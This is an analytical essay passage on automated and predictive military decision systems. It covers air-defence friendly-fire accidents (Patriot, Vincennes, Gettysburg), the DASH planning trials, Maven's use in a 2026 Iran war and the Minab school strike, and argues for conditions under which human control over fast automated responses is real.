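A pre-emptive strike makes a forecast even harder to check. Suppose a system orders 100 strikes and each one destroys the force that was supposedly about to attack. The record will contain 100 strikes and none of the predicted attacks, whether 91 of the warnings were correct or only 9. A commander who requires 91% confidence can't use this record to check whether the system meets that requirement. If the opponent retaliates, the retaliation may even look like the attack the system forecast.

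Retraining on such records can make the software worse. If engineers label every deterred attack as "no attack", the software will learn to treat real signs of attack as harmless. If they label every strike as a success, it will learn to treat its warnings as always right. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe how a model can settle where the data it helps to produce never contradict its predictions, and compare this to an echo chamber.

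Engineers can partly solve this problem in several ways. They can run the system for a trial period without letting it act, though the opponent may behave differently once the system starts acting. They can score predictions whose outcomes are known before any response, such as whether aircraft will refuel by noon. For minor responses, like pointing an extra sensor, they can withhold the response at random and compare the results, but they could not responsibly do this with a response to a suspected missile attack. Track forecasts are easier to check, because engineers can compare a missile's predicted path with the path radar measures, right up to interception.

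### What anomaly filters and red teams can find

White proposes two safeguards against deception: anomaly filters that alert commanders, and red teams that try to fool their own side's systems.

A filter that applies anomaly detection to the system's own inputs can catch a broken sensor, a crude fake or an unfamiliar weapon, but it is much less likely to catch a deception that imitates normal activity, as Egypt's exercises did. An article in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, points out that such sensing systems rely only on probabilities learned from their training data and don't understand context. If an anomaly automatically puts a defence on standby, an attacker can also exploit the filter by deliberately causing an anomaly just before attacking.

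Red teams can find weaknesses that ordinary tests miss, because they search for failures deliberately. They can learn which signs the software relies on too heavily, how easily an enemy could fake them, and whether operators notice. Small Wars Journal's *Success-Induced Orientation Collapse* (2026) recommends red-teaming a system while it is performing well, since success makes people less willing to question its assumptions. Its evidence is an illustrative simulation, but the advice fits Israel's experience with the concept.

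Passing a red team's tests doesn't guarantee that a system will withstand a new opponent. If it passes 300 independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it would fail in fewer than 1% of similar cases. But an opponent doesn't choose cases at random, and one who finds a case where the system fails can use it every time.

The board game Go is a good example because its rules are fixed and both players see everything. Researchers had found simple strategies that beat programs far stronger than any human. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three kinds of defence in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood new opponents trained to beat the defended program, and most of the new attacks were variations on an old one. Newer defences may do better, but a military system must also deal with hidden information and changing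 weapons. Commanders can limit the harm more reliably by restricting what the automatic response can do, because that restriction still holds when a deception succeeds.

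## Automatic air and missile defence and its accidents

Automatic air and missile defences are the best evidence that armed forces can let software fire without a human decision. Some have been in service for more than forty years. White cites the Phalanx gun, the Aegis system and Iron Dome as existing predict-act systems. The US Army's Patriot is another, and the public record of its accidents is unusually full because several official inquiries investigated why it shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

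### From detection to firing

Phalanx is a radar-guided 20 mm gun that serves as a warship's last defence against missiles. One radar searches for approaching objects and another follows any that look threatening. Software checks an object's speed and whether it is on course to hit the ship, then aims the gun at the point where shells and target should meet. The radar also tracks the shells, so the software can correct the aim while the gun is firing. The gun is effective to about 1.5 km, which a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers in five seconds.

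Aegis, which is installed on cruisers and destroyers, defends a much larger area. Its radar tracks many objects at once, and its software combines those tracks with reports from other ships and replies to IFF (identification friend or foe) queries. The queries are coded radio signals that an aircraft's transponder answers automatically. The crew uses this information to decide what each track is. Aegis then calculates an intercept point and guides a long-range missile towards it.

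Patriot does a similar job on land. Its computers distinguish aircraft from missiles, tell some types of missile apart and estimate where missiles will land, according to MIT Technology Review. The crew sees the results as icons on a screen. Crews can also use the landing estimates to save interceptors. In 2003 they did not fire at six Iraqi missiles because of where the missiles were expected to fall, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

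Israel built Iron Dome, its defence against short-range rockets, around the same estimate. Radar follows a rocket after launch, software projects its point of impact, and the battery fires only if the rocket threatens a populated or otherwise protected place. Ignoring air resistance, a rocket that leaves at speed v and angle θ lands at a distance of

R = v² sin(2θ) / g.

An unguided rocket launched at 600 m/s and 45 degrees has a range R of about 36.7 km. A 1% error in the measured speed moves the predicted impact point by about 730 m, which could be the distance between a field and a suburb. Every further second of tracking shrinks the error, and the rocket can't manoeuvre in the meantime.

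The operating mode determines which step waits for a person.

| System | What a person does in the less automatic modes | What a person does in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| **Phalanx** | Orders the gun to fire at a target that the software has selected | Sets limits beforehand; can stop the gun |
| **Aegis** | Identifies the track and orders or approves the launch | Sets the firing rules beforehand; can stop a launch |
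| **Patriot** | Authorises each engagement | Can halt an engagement before launch |
| **Iron Dome** | Approves each launch | Sets the protected areas beforehand; can stop a launch |

A Patriot operator can also abort an interceptor in flight. White describes Iron Dome as firing automatically, but press accounts also describe soldiers approving launches. The table's last row therefore shows what each arrangement would leave to the crew, not how often Israel uses each one.

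### Why missile defence suits automation

Air and missile defence suits automation because the warning is short, a missile's path can be predicted from physics, few other kinds of object behave like an attacking missile, and the defended area is small enough for the system's users to know what else is likely to be there. The short warning is the strongest of these reasons. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked with Patriot for more than 35 years and became one of the sharpest critics of how the Army used it. Yet in *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) accepts that engaging a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for a person to direct each step, and that a mass attack could overwhelm a crew that tried to.

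Patriot performed well against missiles in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory panel to the US defence secretary, found that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their assigned areas. It counted eight as certain successes and the ninth as probable. None of the nine missiles caused any damage or deaths. The sample is small, however, and even nine successes in nine attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 72%.

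The other conditions can fail even for a simple gun. In 1991 the Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett, in automatic mode, fired at a cloud of radar-reflecting strips that the battleship USS Missouri had launched as a decoy, and some shells hit the Missouri. In a 1996 exercise the Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down a US aircraft that was towing its practice target. Nobody died in either accident, but in both a friendly ship or aircraft was in a space that the gun's users needed to keep clear.

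Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s US system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit and a mistaken shot would hardly have mattered. Patriot had a harder job because it works at lower altitudes, among aircraft. Hawley's early studies found its engagement software too "brittle" for that setting, meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode, but in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to it to engage Iraqi Scud missiles. According to Hawley, the Army came home overconfident and kept relying on the mode.

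The airspace over Iraq and Kuwait in 2003 was very different from the one Safeguard was designed to defend. The Defense Science Board compares nine missile engagements with about 41,000 coalition aircraft flights, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile engaged.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF inquiry, Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, and displayed it as coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in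 self-defence, as their rules allowed.

The software's criteria for such a missile were very broad because they covered the many types in use worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought criteria based on the missiles Iraq actually had would have been much tighter. It also concluded that the aircraft's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it, perhaps because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The battery could reach its headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The ministry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from others, not that it was in automatic mode.

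The inquiry believed that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the target had really been a missile, and the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the US inquiry found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. If that finding is right, other crews who followed the same rules could have repeated the accident.

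The crew's role in the decision is less clear. The ministry writes that the crew launched the missile, while Hawley traces both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. The difference may have mattered little in practice, since Hawley argues that any automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

The Army's response to the loss of the Tornado contributed to the next friendly-fire loss. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that commanders could take a second look before anything fired. In early April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. Hawley reports that the tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order had the effect of an order to fire, and the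 first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker, detected a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a missile, and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported the official finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the Navy jet for an Iraqi missile. Hawley's more specific account explains why the agreement between the three sites was weak evidence. If the same interference had affected both batteries' radars, the batteries were repeating one error. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the U.S. missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, because the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged.

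The two friendly aircraft engaged by mistake accounted for two of the 11 Patriot engagements by US units, or 18%. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the Army considered this rate unacceptable. Across 41,000 flights, however, the two errors amount to about one in 20,000. The difference is a wartime example of the base-rate problem. Because so many friendly aircraft were in view, even a very low error rate made almost a fifth of the engagements mistakes.

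Many of the causes were years old. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot's software misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training and procedures did not reflect this. Officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for twelve years, and the Army admitted in a briefing, described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied". The ministry considered the crew that shot down the Tornado fully trained, but the US Army's own board objected to the training standard itself and considered Patriot "too lethal" for crews with so little training.

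The reviewers mostly wanted more human control. The Defense Science Board said that a largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but not this war, and recommended changing the software, displays and training to involve operators more. It also wanted improvements to IFF, which had performed badly in exercises for years. The U.S. Army (2004) added satellite radio links to battalion headquarters, and instructors began teaching crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

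Tighter control over firing can also weaken a defence. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive before approval can be given, so in Hawley's view the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. After the change, Iraq launched no more missiles for Patriot to intercept.

### The Vincennes: good data, wrong conclusion

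On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's sensors were largely right, but the crew misread them. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) recovered data from the ship's Aegis computers, which showed the aircraft climbing steadily to about 13,500 feet and sending only a civilian IFF code. The crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter and, in the last half-minute or so, that it was descending towards them.

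The encounter took seven minutes and eight seconds from detection to impact. The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian speedboats at the time, and one of its own guns had jammed. Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late from an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. An operator saw a military identification friend or foe (IFF) code and announced a possible F-14. The code probably came from another aircraft, because the operator had left the IFF equipment pointed at the airfield while the airliner flew away from it. Several people then repeated the identification over the internal circuits, and hardly anyone questioned it.

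The 1988 investigation could not explain the reports of a descent. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a US Navy history, suggests that they came from a change of track number. The airliner was first tracked as 4474. When the computers matched it to a track from another ship, USS Sides, they gave it that ship's number, 4131, and later 4474 was assigned to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier. When the captain asked about 4474, he was given correct information about the jet instead of the airliner. If this is what happened, human error is only part of the explanation, because the software had changed the airliner's track number during the emergency.

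Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the captain, who had less than five minutes to decide after learning of the possible threat. Crowe doubted that the altitude error was decisive. The aircraft was flying straight at the ship from a military airfield and had not answered repeated warnings. Cox reports that other naval officers blamed the captain's aggressiveness for putting the ship in that position. The commander of the Sides, which had a less capable radar, judged the aircraft to be an airliner because it was climbing, emitted no fighter radar signals and did not react when the Sides aimed its missile radar at it. But he assumed that the Vincennes had better information and kept his judgement to himself.

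Whether Aegis in automatic mode would have spared the airliner depends on the firing rule. Given the data in its computers, the system would not have fired under a rule that required a military IFF code or a descent. It would have fired under a rule covering any unidentified aircraft that flew toward the ship, ignored warnings and came within ten miles, and Crowe defended the captain on similar grounds. Crowe also noted that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. He proposed improving the displays, for example by showing on the large screen whether a track was climbing or descending.

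### Misidentifications since 2024

In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that was about to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and cruise missiles at the ships, and the Gettysburg's crew mistook the aircraft for one of the missiles. Both aviators ejected and survived. A second missile from the Gettysburg passed one or two plane lengths behind another F/A-18, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which summarises the Navy's investigation.

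The cruiser's IFF equipment had been failing intermittently, and the people on watch did not know it wasn't working. The data link that shares aircraft positions had also dropped out repeatedly. The ship had reduced its radar coverage to land a helicopter, and the radar plane overhead also had problems. Some crew members called for a ceasefire, but others ignored or did not hear them. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) emphasises the lack of joint training, and the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) also describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

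Investigators held the commanding officer responsible and called the decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent". They also found that the IFF software fault affected other ships. A person decided to fire based on poor information, so the incident resembles the loss of the Tornado more than that of Flight 655. As with the Tornado more than twenty years earlier, a crew expecting missiles treated a missing IFF reply as a sign of a threat.

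The war with Iran that began in 2026 has produced more cases, but so far they provide little evidence about automation. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US F-15Es on the third day of the war, and all six crew members survived, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who suspect at least one piloted Kuwaiti fighter, rather than a missile battery. On 4 December 2026, another US aircraft brought down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. The investigation is still open, according to Toropin (2026) in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*.

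People with and without automatic weapons misidentify aircraft. We cannot tell from these cases which group does so more often, because we would need to know how many aircraft each group correctly left alone.

### From incoming weapons to expected movements

Supporters of more automation can argue that armed forces have let software fire without human approval for decades, that it has stopped real missiles, and that people make terrible mistakes too. On this view, responding automatically to an opponent's expected movements would extend an existing practice.

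The accidents are a problem for this argument because most of them involved mistakes about what an aircraft was and what it was there to do. In these cases the system had correctly tracked where the aircraft was and roughly where it was going. The Tornado was flying towards the battery, and Flight 655 was approaching the Vincennes. The false track of April 2003 is the exception. Automatic defence has earned its good record by tracking motion, but a system that acted on expected movements would depend on judgements about purpose, which are the source of much of the bad record.

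Even if a predictive system made errors only at Patriot's rate, about one for every 20,000 friendly flights, it would respond wrongly about once every 20 days if it examined 1,000 troop, ship and aircraft movements a day. A defence that fires only at objects approaching a ship can limit its mistakes to the space around the ship, but a response to an opponent's movements would often take effect on or near the opponent's territory, where a mistake would look like an attack.

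Some of what armed forces have learned also applies to predictive command and control. Commanders can restrict any automatic response to a stated area, period and class of target. Designers can have the system classify targets against the local threat instead of a worldwide list, make crews aware of known faults, and show clearly when an identification signal is missing rather than negative. The April 2003 order to ready the launchers is especially relevant to White's proposal to make standby an automatic default, because standby is safe only if everyone knows exactly which command ends it and what the software will do next.

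Golden Dome, the missile shield the United States is planning, would fall between extending an existing task and adding a new one. The executive order that began the programme in January 2025 calls for interceptors in space that can hit missiles in the boost phase, while their engines are still burning. That phase lasts only a few minutes, so there would be strong pressure to automate the decision to launch an interceptor, though the order does not specify which decisions software would make. Boost-phase interception would still respond to a missile already in flight. But it would happen near or above the opponent's territory, and the software would have to distinguish attacks from tests and space launches.

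The same order also calls for ways to defeat missile attacks before launch, when there is no trajectory to project. The decision to act would then depend on a forecast of what the opponent was about to do.

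## Decision speed: what is gained and what time remains

The usual argument for letting software respond on its own is that the side that decides faster gains an advantage, and people are the slowest part of deciding, so software should decide without them. US officials often state the claim about advantage as fact. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, an official account of a 2026 experiment, Henley writes that forces "must make decisions faster than any adversary". The rest of the argument is weaker and usually goes unstated.

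Speed gives an advantage when the situation will change before a slower side can act. Suppose a mobile missile launcher stops for 30 minutes. A force that needs 40 minutes to find it, plan a strike and hit it will be too late, but cutting the time to 25 minutes makes the strike possible. A further cut to five minutes matters less, though it helps with launchers that stop only briefly. Against a building that will still be there next week, speed gains almost nothing, unless the attacker wants to hit many buildings before the enemy can react.

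Human decisions often take less time than other steps. Suppose a strike on a newly reported target takes three hours of waiting for a satellite to pass, 10 minutes to send the images, 16 minutes to plan, an hour to get approval, and 90 minutes for aircraft to fly there. The total is 356 minutes. Software that plans in eight seconds saves about 16 minutes, or less than 5%. A second satellite might shorten the wait by an hour or more.

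People may spend most of the hour for approval trying to reach someone who can give it. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs an Air Force team developing battle-management software, points out in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that an officer managing an air battle has no authority to order a space or cyber operation and can only prepare options for a general. Giving that authority to someone in the same room would save much of the hour and still leave a person in charge. Political consent can take far longer. NATO, for example, needs consensus among 32 governments.

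Removing people may be a mistake even where they are the slowest step, because the time they take can be useful. In June 1980, US officers took some minutes to work out that their warning data were false. Whether a response can wait for such a check depends on the threat.

### Seconds, minutes and days

| Threat | Time available | Does it need an automatic response? |
|---|---|---|
| **Missile at 900 m/s, first seen at 30 km** | 33 seconds | Often, especially if several arrive together |
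| **Long-range ballistic missile** | Up to about 30 minutes | Software must aim any interceptors; people have time to authorise them and to decide on retaliation |
| **Ground forces massing at a border** | Days or weeks | No |

A ship's crew can use only part of the 33 seconds to decide. Suppose the radar needs five seconds to establish a track and the launcher needs two seconds to fire. The interceptor averages 700 m/s and must hit the missile at least 3 km from the ship. The missile reaches that distance after 30 seconds, and the interceptor takes 4.3 seconds to get there, so the interceptor must leave the ship within 25.7 seconds. Subtracting the seven seconds for tracking and launching leaves about 19 seconds for the decision.

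A trained crew that is expecting an attack could approve one shot in the 19 seconds available. If the crew needs three seconds to see that the first interceptor has missed and fire another, the first must meet the missile by 22.7 seconds. The interceptor and missile approach each other at 1,600 m/s, so the first interceptor must launch by about 9 seconds, which leaves the crew only two seconds to decide if it wants time for a second shot. If eight missiles arrived together, the crew would have less than two and a half seconds for each, even if it fired only one interceptor at each. A captain therefore has good reason to pre-authorise the defences in these conditions.

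The 33 seconds depends on the sensor as well as the missile. Because the Earth is curved, a radar can see a low-flying missile only out to roughly

d = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres,

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. A radar 20 m above the sea sees a missile flying at 10 m when it is about 31 km away. A radar aircraft at 3,000 m could see it at about 239 km, more than four minutes before impact. If the aircraft can pass the track to the ship, it gains the crew far more time than any faster way of making the decision.

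A long-range ballistic missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine nearby may take less than half that. Suppose satellites report a launch after two minutes, radars confirm it after 12, and bombers must leave their bases by minute 25 to escape. Leaders have 13 minutes after confirmation. That is very little time for such a decision, but enough for people to compare independent sensors, as officers did in 1979 and 1980. A country with missile submarines at sea can also retaliate after an attack, so it need not decide within the half-hour whether to retaliate.

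When an army masses at a border, leaders have days of warning, and they spend most of that time working out what the build-up means and whether to respond. Israel saw Egypt's forces gathering in 1973 but misread the build-up, and faster analysis based on the same beliefs would have reached the same wrong conclusion.

### What the DASH trials measured

The best-known evidence that software decides faster than people comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments in Las Vegas. They tested planning for friendly forces, not forecasts of an enemy.

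In DASH-2, in the summer of 2025, people and software planned how to strike given targets with given aircraft and weapons. People produced three plans in about 16 minutes and software produced ten in about eight seconds, which is about 400 times as fast per plan. Major General Robert Claude, who described the results in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), said not all of the software's plans were viable. The errors were subtle. Claude's example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon that didn't allow for cloud.

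The official release was more positive. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance" and adds that one change to an algorithm would have raised the validity of its recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. The two accounts are compatible if people also made many mistakes. But a person still needs time to find the software's mistakes. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At one minute per solution, checking 6,000 would take 100 hours. A commander could check only the top three for each problem in about an hour, but then the software's ranking would determine which options the commander saw.

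Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best software in DASH-3 that autumn produced plans in under a minute, and that 97% of them were viable and tactically valid. People from the US, Canadian and British forces took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard.

Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* reports that the Air Force did the scoring. The Air Force was also running the programme that would use the tools. Neither Breaking Defense nor Henley says whether the assessors knew which plans came from software. The officers who graded CADET's plans two decades earlier did not know, which makes that test more convincing on this point. No enemy tried to defeat the plans, so "viable" means only that assessors thought a plan would work.

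The comparison also measures the best software against typical people. Seven teams built tools, and picking the highest scorer of seven would make any group look better. If seven human teams had averaged 48%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the best of them would be expected to score about 68% even if they all used the same method. Still, an air force can buy the best tool and copy it to every headquarters, which it cannot do with its best planner. The comparison is therefore fair for a buyer, provided the winning tool does as well on new problems.

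Ohlund gave Breaking Defense other reasons for caution. The organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, which people forgot or misremembered under pressure. The company behind the 97% score had reformatted all of it for its software in advance. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

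The simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers added effects such as airfield closures by hand. The 97% figure may therefore be a poor measure of whether the software had overcome the kind of error Claude described in DASH-2.

In May 2026, a follow-on experiment linked three kinds of tools, which identified objects, matched them with weapons or other capabilities, and wrote courses of action. One officer told DefenseScoop that the team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. Some of that gain could have come from the week's practice. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a later round but gives no figures for speed or accuracy.

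The trials are good evidence that software can write many plans very quickly, but weaker evidence that the plans are better. They provide no reason to remove the person who chooses among the plans. Claude expected to need a human in the loop "for the foreseeable future".

### Maven in NATO and the Iran war

Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, is the main system of this kind in service. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone video. AFCEA reports that Google, the first main contractor, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and that in 2024 the US Army awarded a five-year, $480 million contract.

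*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven now works. It combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and proposes a course of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. A commander can select the target and the strike package by clicking on a screen, whereas staff previously consulted eight or nine systems. After a strike, Maven can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. From late 2024 it also used Anthropic's language model Claude. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic for refusing to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has turned to OpenAI and others.

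NATO's operational command chose Maven in April 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). The system reached what NATO (2026) calls full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026 and is cleared to run on NATO's classified network. In one exercise it automated the opposing force's responses. About 550 people have used it at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, according to *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026), an essay in Military Strategy Magazine by the strategy professor M.L.R. Smith. Smith argues that judgement becomes more important as machines make analysis plentiful.

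The United States used Maven in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped US and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by US forces in the first 38 days.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, but each review can take longer than that because many teams can work at once. The number of teams needed is the rate at which targets arrive multiplied by the time spent on each, so giving every target 30 minutes would take about 21 teams working around the clock. Fifty teams could spend 72 minutes on each. Staff can also examine fixed targets long before a war. One therefore cannot conclude from the average alone that the reviews were hasty.

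Parallel teams do not solve every problem, however. If one commander had to approve all 1,000 strikes, they would have had at most about 86 seconds for each, even without sleeping. Extra teams also cannot correct an error in a database that they all use. And if 1% of targets are still mistaken, going from 100 to 1,000 strikes a day raises the daily number of mistakes from one to ten.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March that AI tools helped leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react", and Klare reports that officials credit rapid retargeting with preventing Iran from rebuilding its forces. Yet almost nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few tankers using the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with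 military victory". The war shows that a large advantage in targeting speed may not decide a war, but it doesn't show that speed has no value, because a slower campaign might have gone worse.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Egypt Independent gives Iranian state media's death toll of 168 children and 14 adults, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites an estimate of 120 children killed. The school's site had once been part of a military base.

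President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike, then said he was not certain who was responsible, and then promised to accept the Pentagon's findings, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. More than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released those findings. Lawmakers demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). A US official told Egypt Independent that investigators had submitted findings in April, but that the military needed to look further because the failures went back years and involved several layers.

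Most accounts agree that the United States fired the missile and that its information about the site was out of date. They disagree about why nobody corrected it.

Critics of military AI suspected that software had chosen the school. Klare reports a preliminary Central Command assessment that partly supports them. It found that US maps did not show that the building had been converted to civilian use, and that the site was on an AI-generated target list that people had not adequately supervised. But officials blamed human error, telling The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have been the cause.

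In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and people familiar with the campaign went further, saying that the compound had probably come from a list of fixed targets that people had compiled over decades and military lawyers had reviewed. They said AI mainly helped to find unknown or moving targets. In their view, it might have prevented the strike, because satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Both accounts could be partly right if analysts listed the compound years ago and software later ranked it or assigned a weapon to it.

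Two later reports describe missed chances to correct the record. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unseen because military systems did not share data. Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, even though the targeting platform displayed alerts. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarises the CNN account.

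In The Decoder's version, the failure was one of communication, which better-connected software might have prevented but faster decisions would not. CNN's version is more damaging to the case for speed. If it is correct, the software rightly flagged the target as doubtful, and people overrode the alert to save time even though the target could not move. Checking such alerts need not have taken long. If 50 of the first 1,000 targets had carried them and each had needed four hours of an analyst's time, 25 analysts could have checked them all in one eight-hour shift.

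CNN's sources are anonymous, and nobody outside the government can settle the dispute without the Pentagon's findings. The public evidence does not establish that AI selected the school. It also does not suggest that removing people from the decision would have prevented the strike, since an automatic system that used the same database and ignored the same alerts would have hit the school too.

Some observers worry more about the next war than this one. Shanahan, Project Maven's founding director, told Albergotti there was a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review". The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) similarly concludes that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation.

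### Does forecasting give leaders more time?

Supporters of predictive systems can reply that a good forecast gives leaders more time to think, because they learn of an attack earlier. VanHerck made this case for the GIDE experiments. Startmag's *NATO embraces Palantir to monitor Russia* describes a similar use of Maven, which would quickly flag units of Russia's 76th Air Assault Division near the border with Estonia.

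The time available for a decision is the length of the warning minus the time needed to carry out the response. Suppose reinforcements take three days to reach a border and analysts would normally recognise a coming attack four days ahead. Leaders then have one day to decide. If software detects the attack seven days ahead, they have four. For slow threats, earlier warning gains much more time than any tool could save by shortening a planning meeting.

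The earliest signs are usually the least certain. If the software puts the chance of attack at 5% a week ahead and at 50% only four days ahead, leaders who want a 50% chance before sending troops still have one day to decide. They can use the three days between the two forecasts for less drastic steps, such as redirecting satellites, consulting allies or asking Moscow for an explanation. This extra time is especially valuable to an alliance that needs 32 governments to agree. But frequent false alarms would use up leaders' attention and might lead them to ignore the next warning.

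Forecasting allows more time for human judgement only if someone has arranged for a person to use it. A predict-act system would waste that time, because it would respond at once to a warning that a leader could have spent days questioning.

An early forecast may be most useful for making later decisions less rushed. A warning that an attack is possible within the hour could justify launching a radar aircraft, though not firing at anything. With the aircraft in the air, the ship's crew would have more than four minutes, instead of 33 seconds, to judge an incoming missile.

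## Human control of responses faster than human judgment

A captain facing eight missiles at once has less than two and a half seconds to judge each one. If the ship's software required a button press before every shot, the log would record that a person had approved each one, but the captain would have had no real chance to notice a mistake. The requirement would slow the ship's response without giving the captain any more control over it.

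People control a response only if their judgement can change what happens. For that they need:

- enough time to judge the case in front of them;
- information that does not all come from the machine they are judging;
- an understanding of when the machine tends to be wrong;
- the authority to refuse;
- a way to stop the response that works in time.

Losing any one of these five can be enough to lose control. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold at once only 59% of the time.

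Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give a similar list in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which draws on psychology, law and computer science. They ask whether overseers receive the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They also ask whether overseers have the authority, skill and willingness to step in, and whether any available action would work. They warn that without these conditions, oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no means of doing so.

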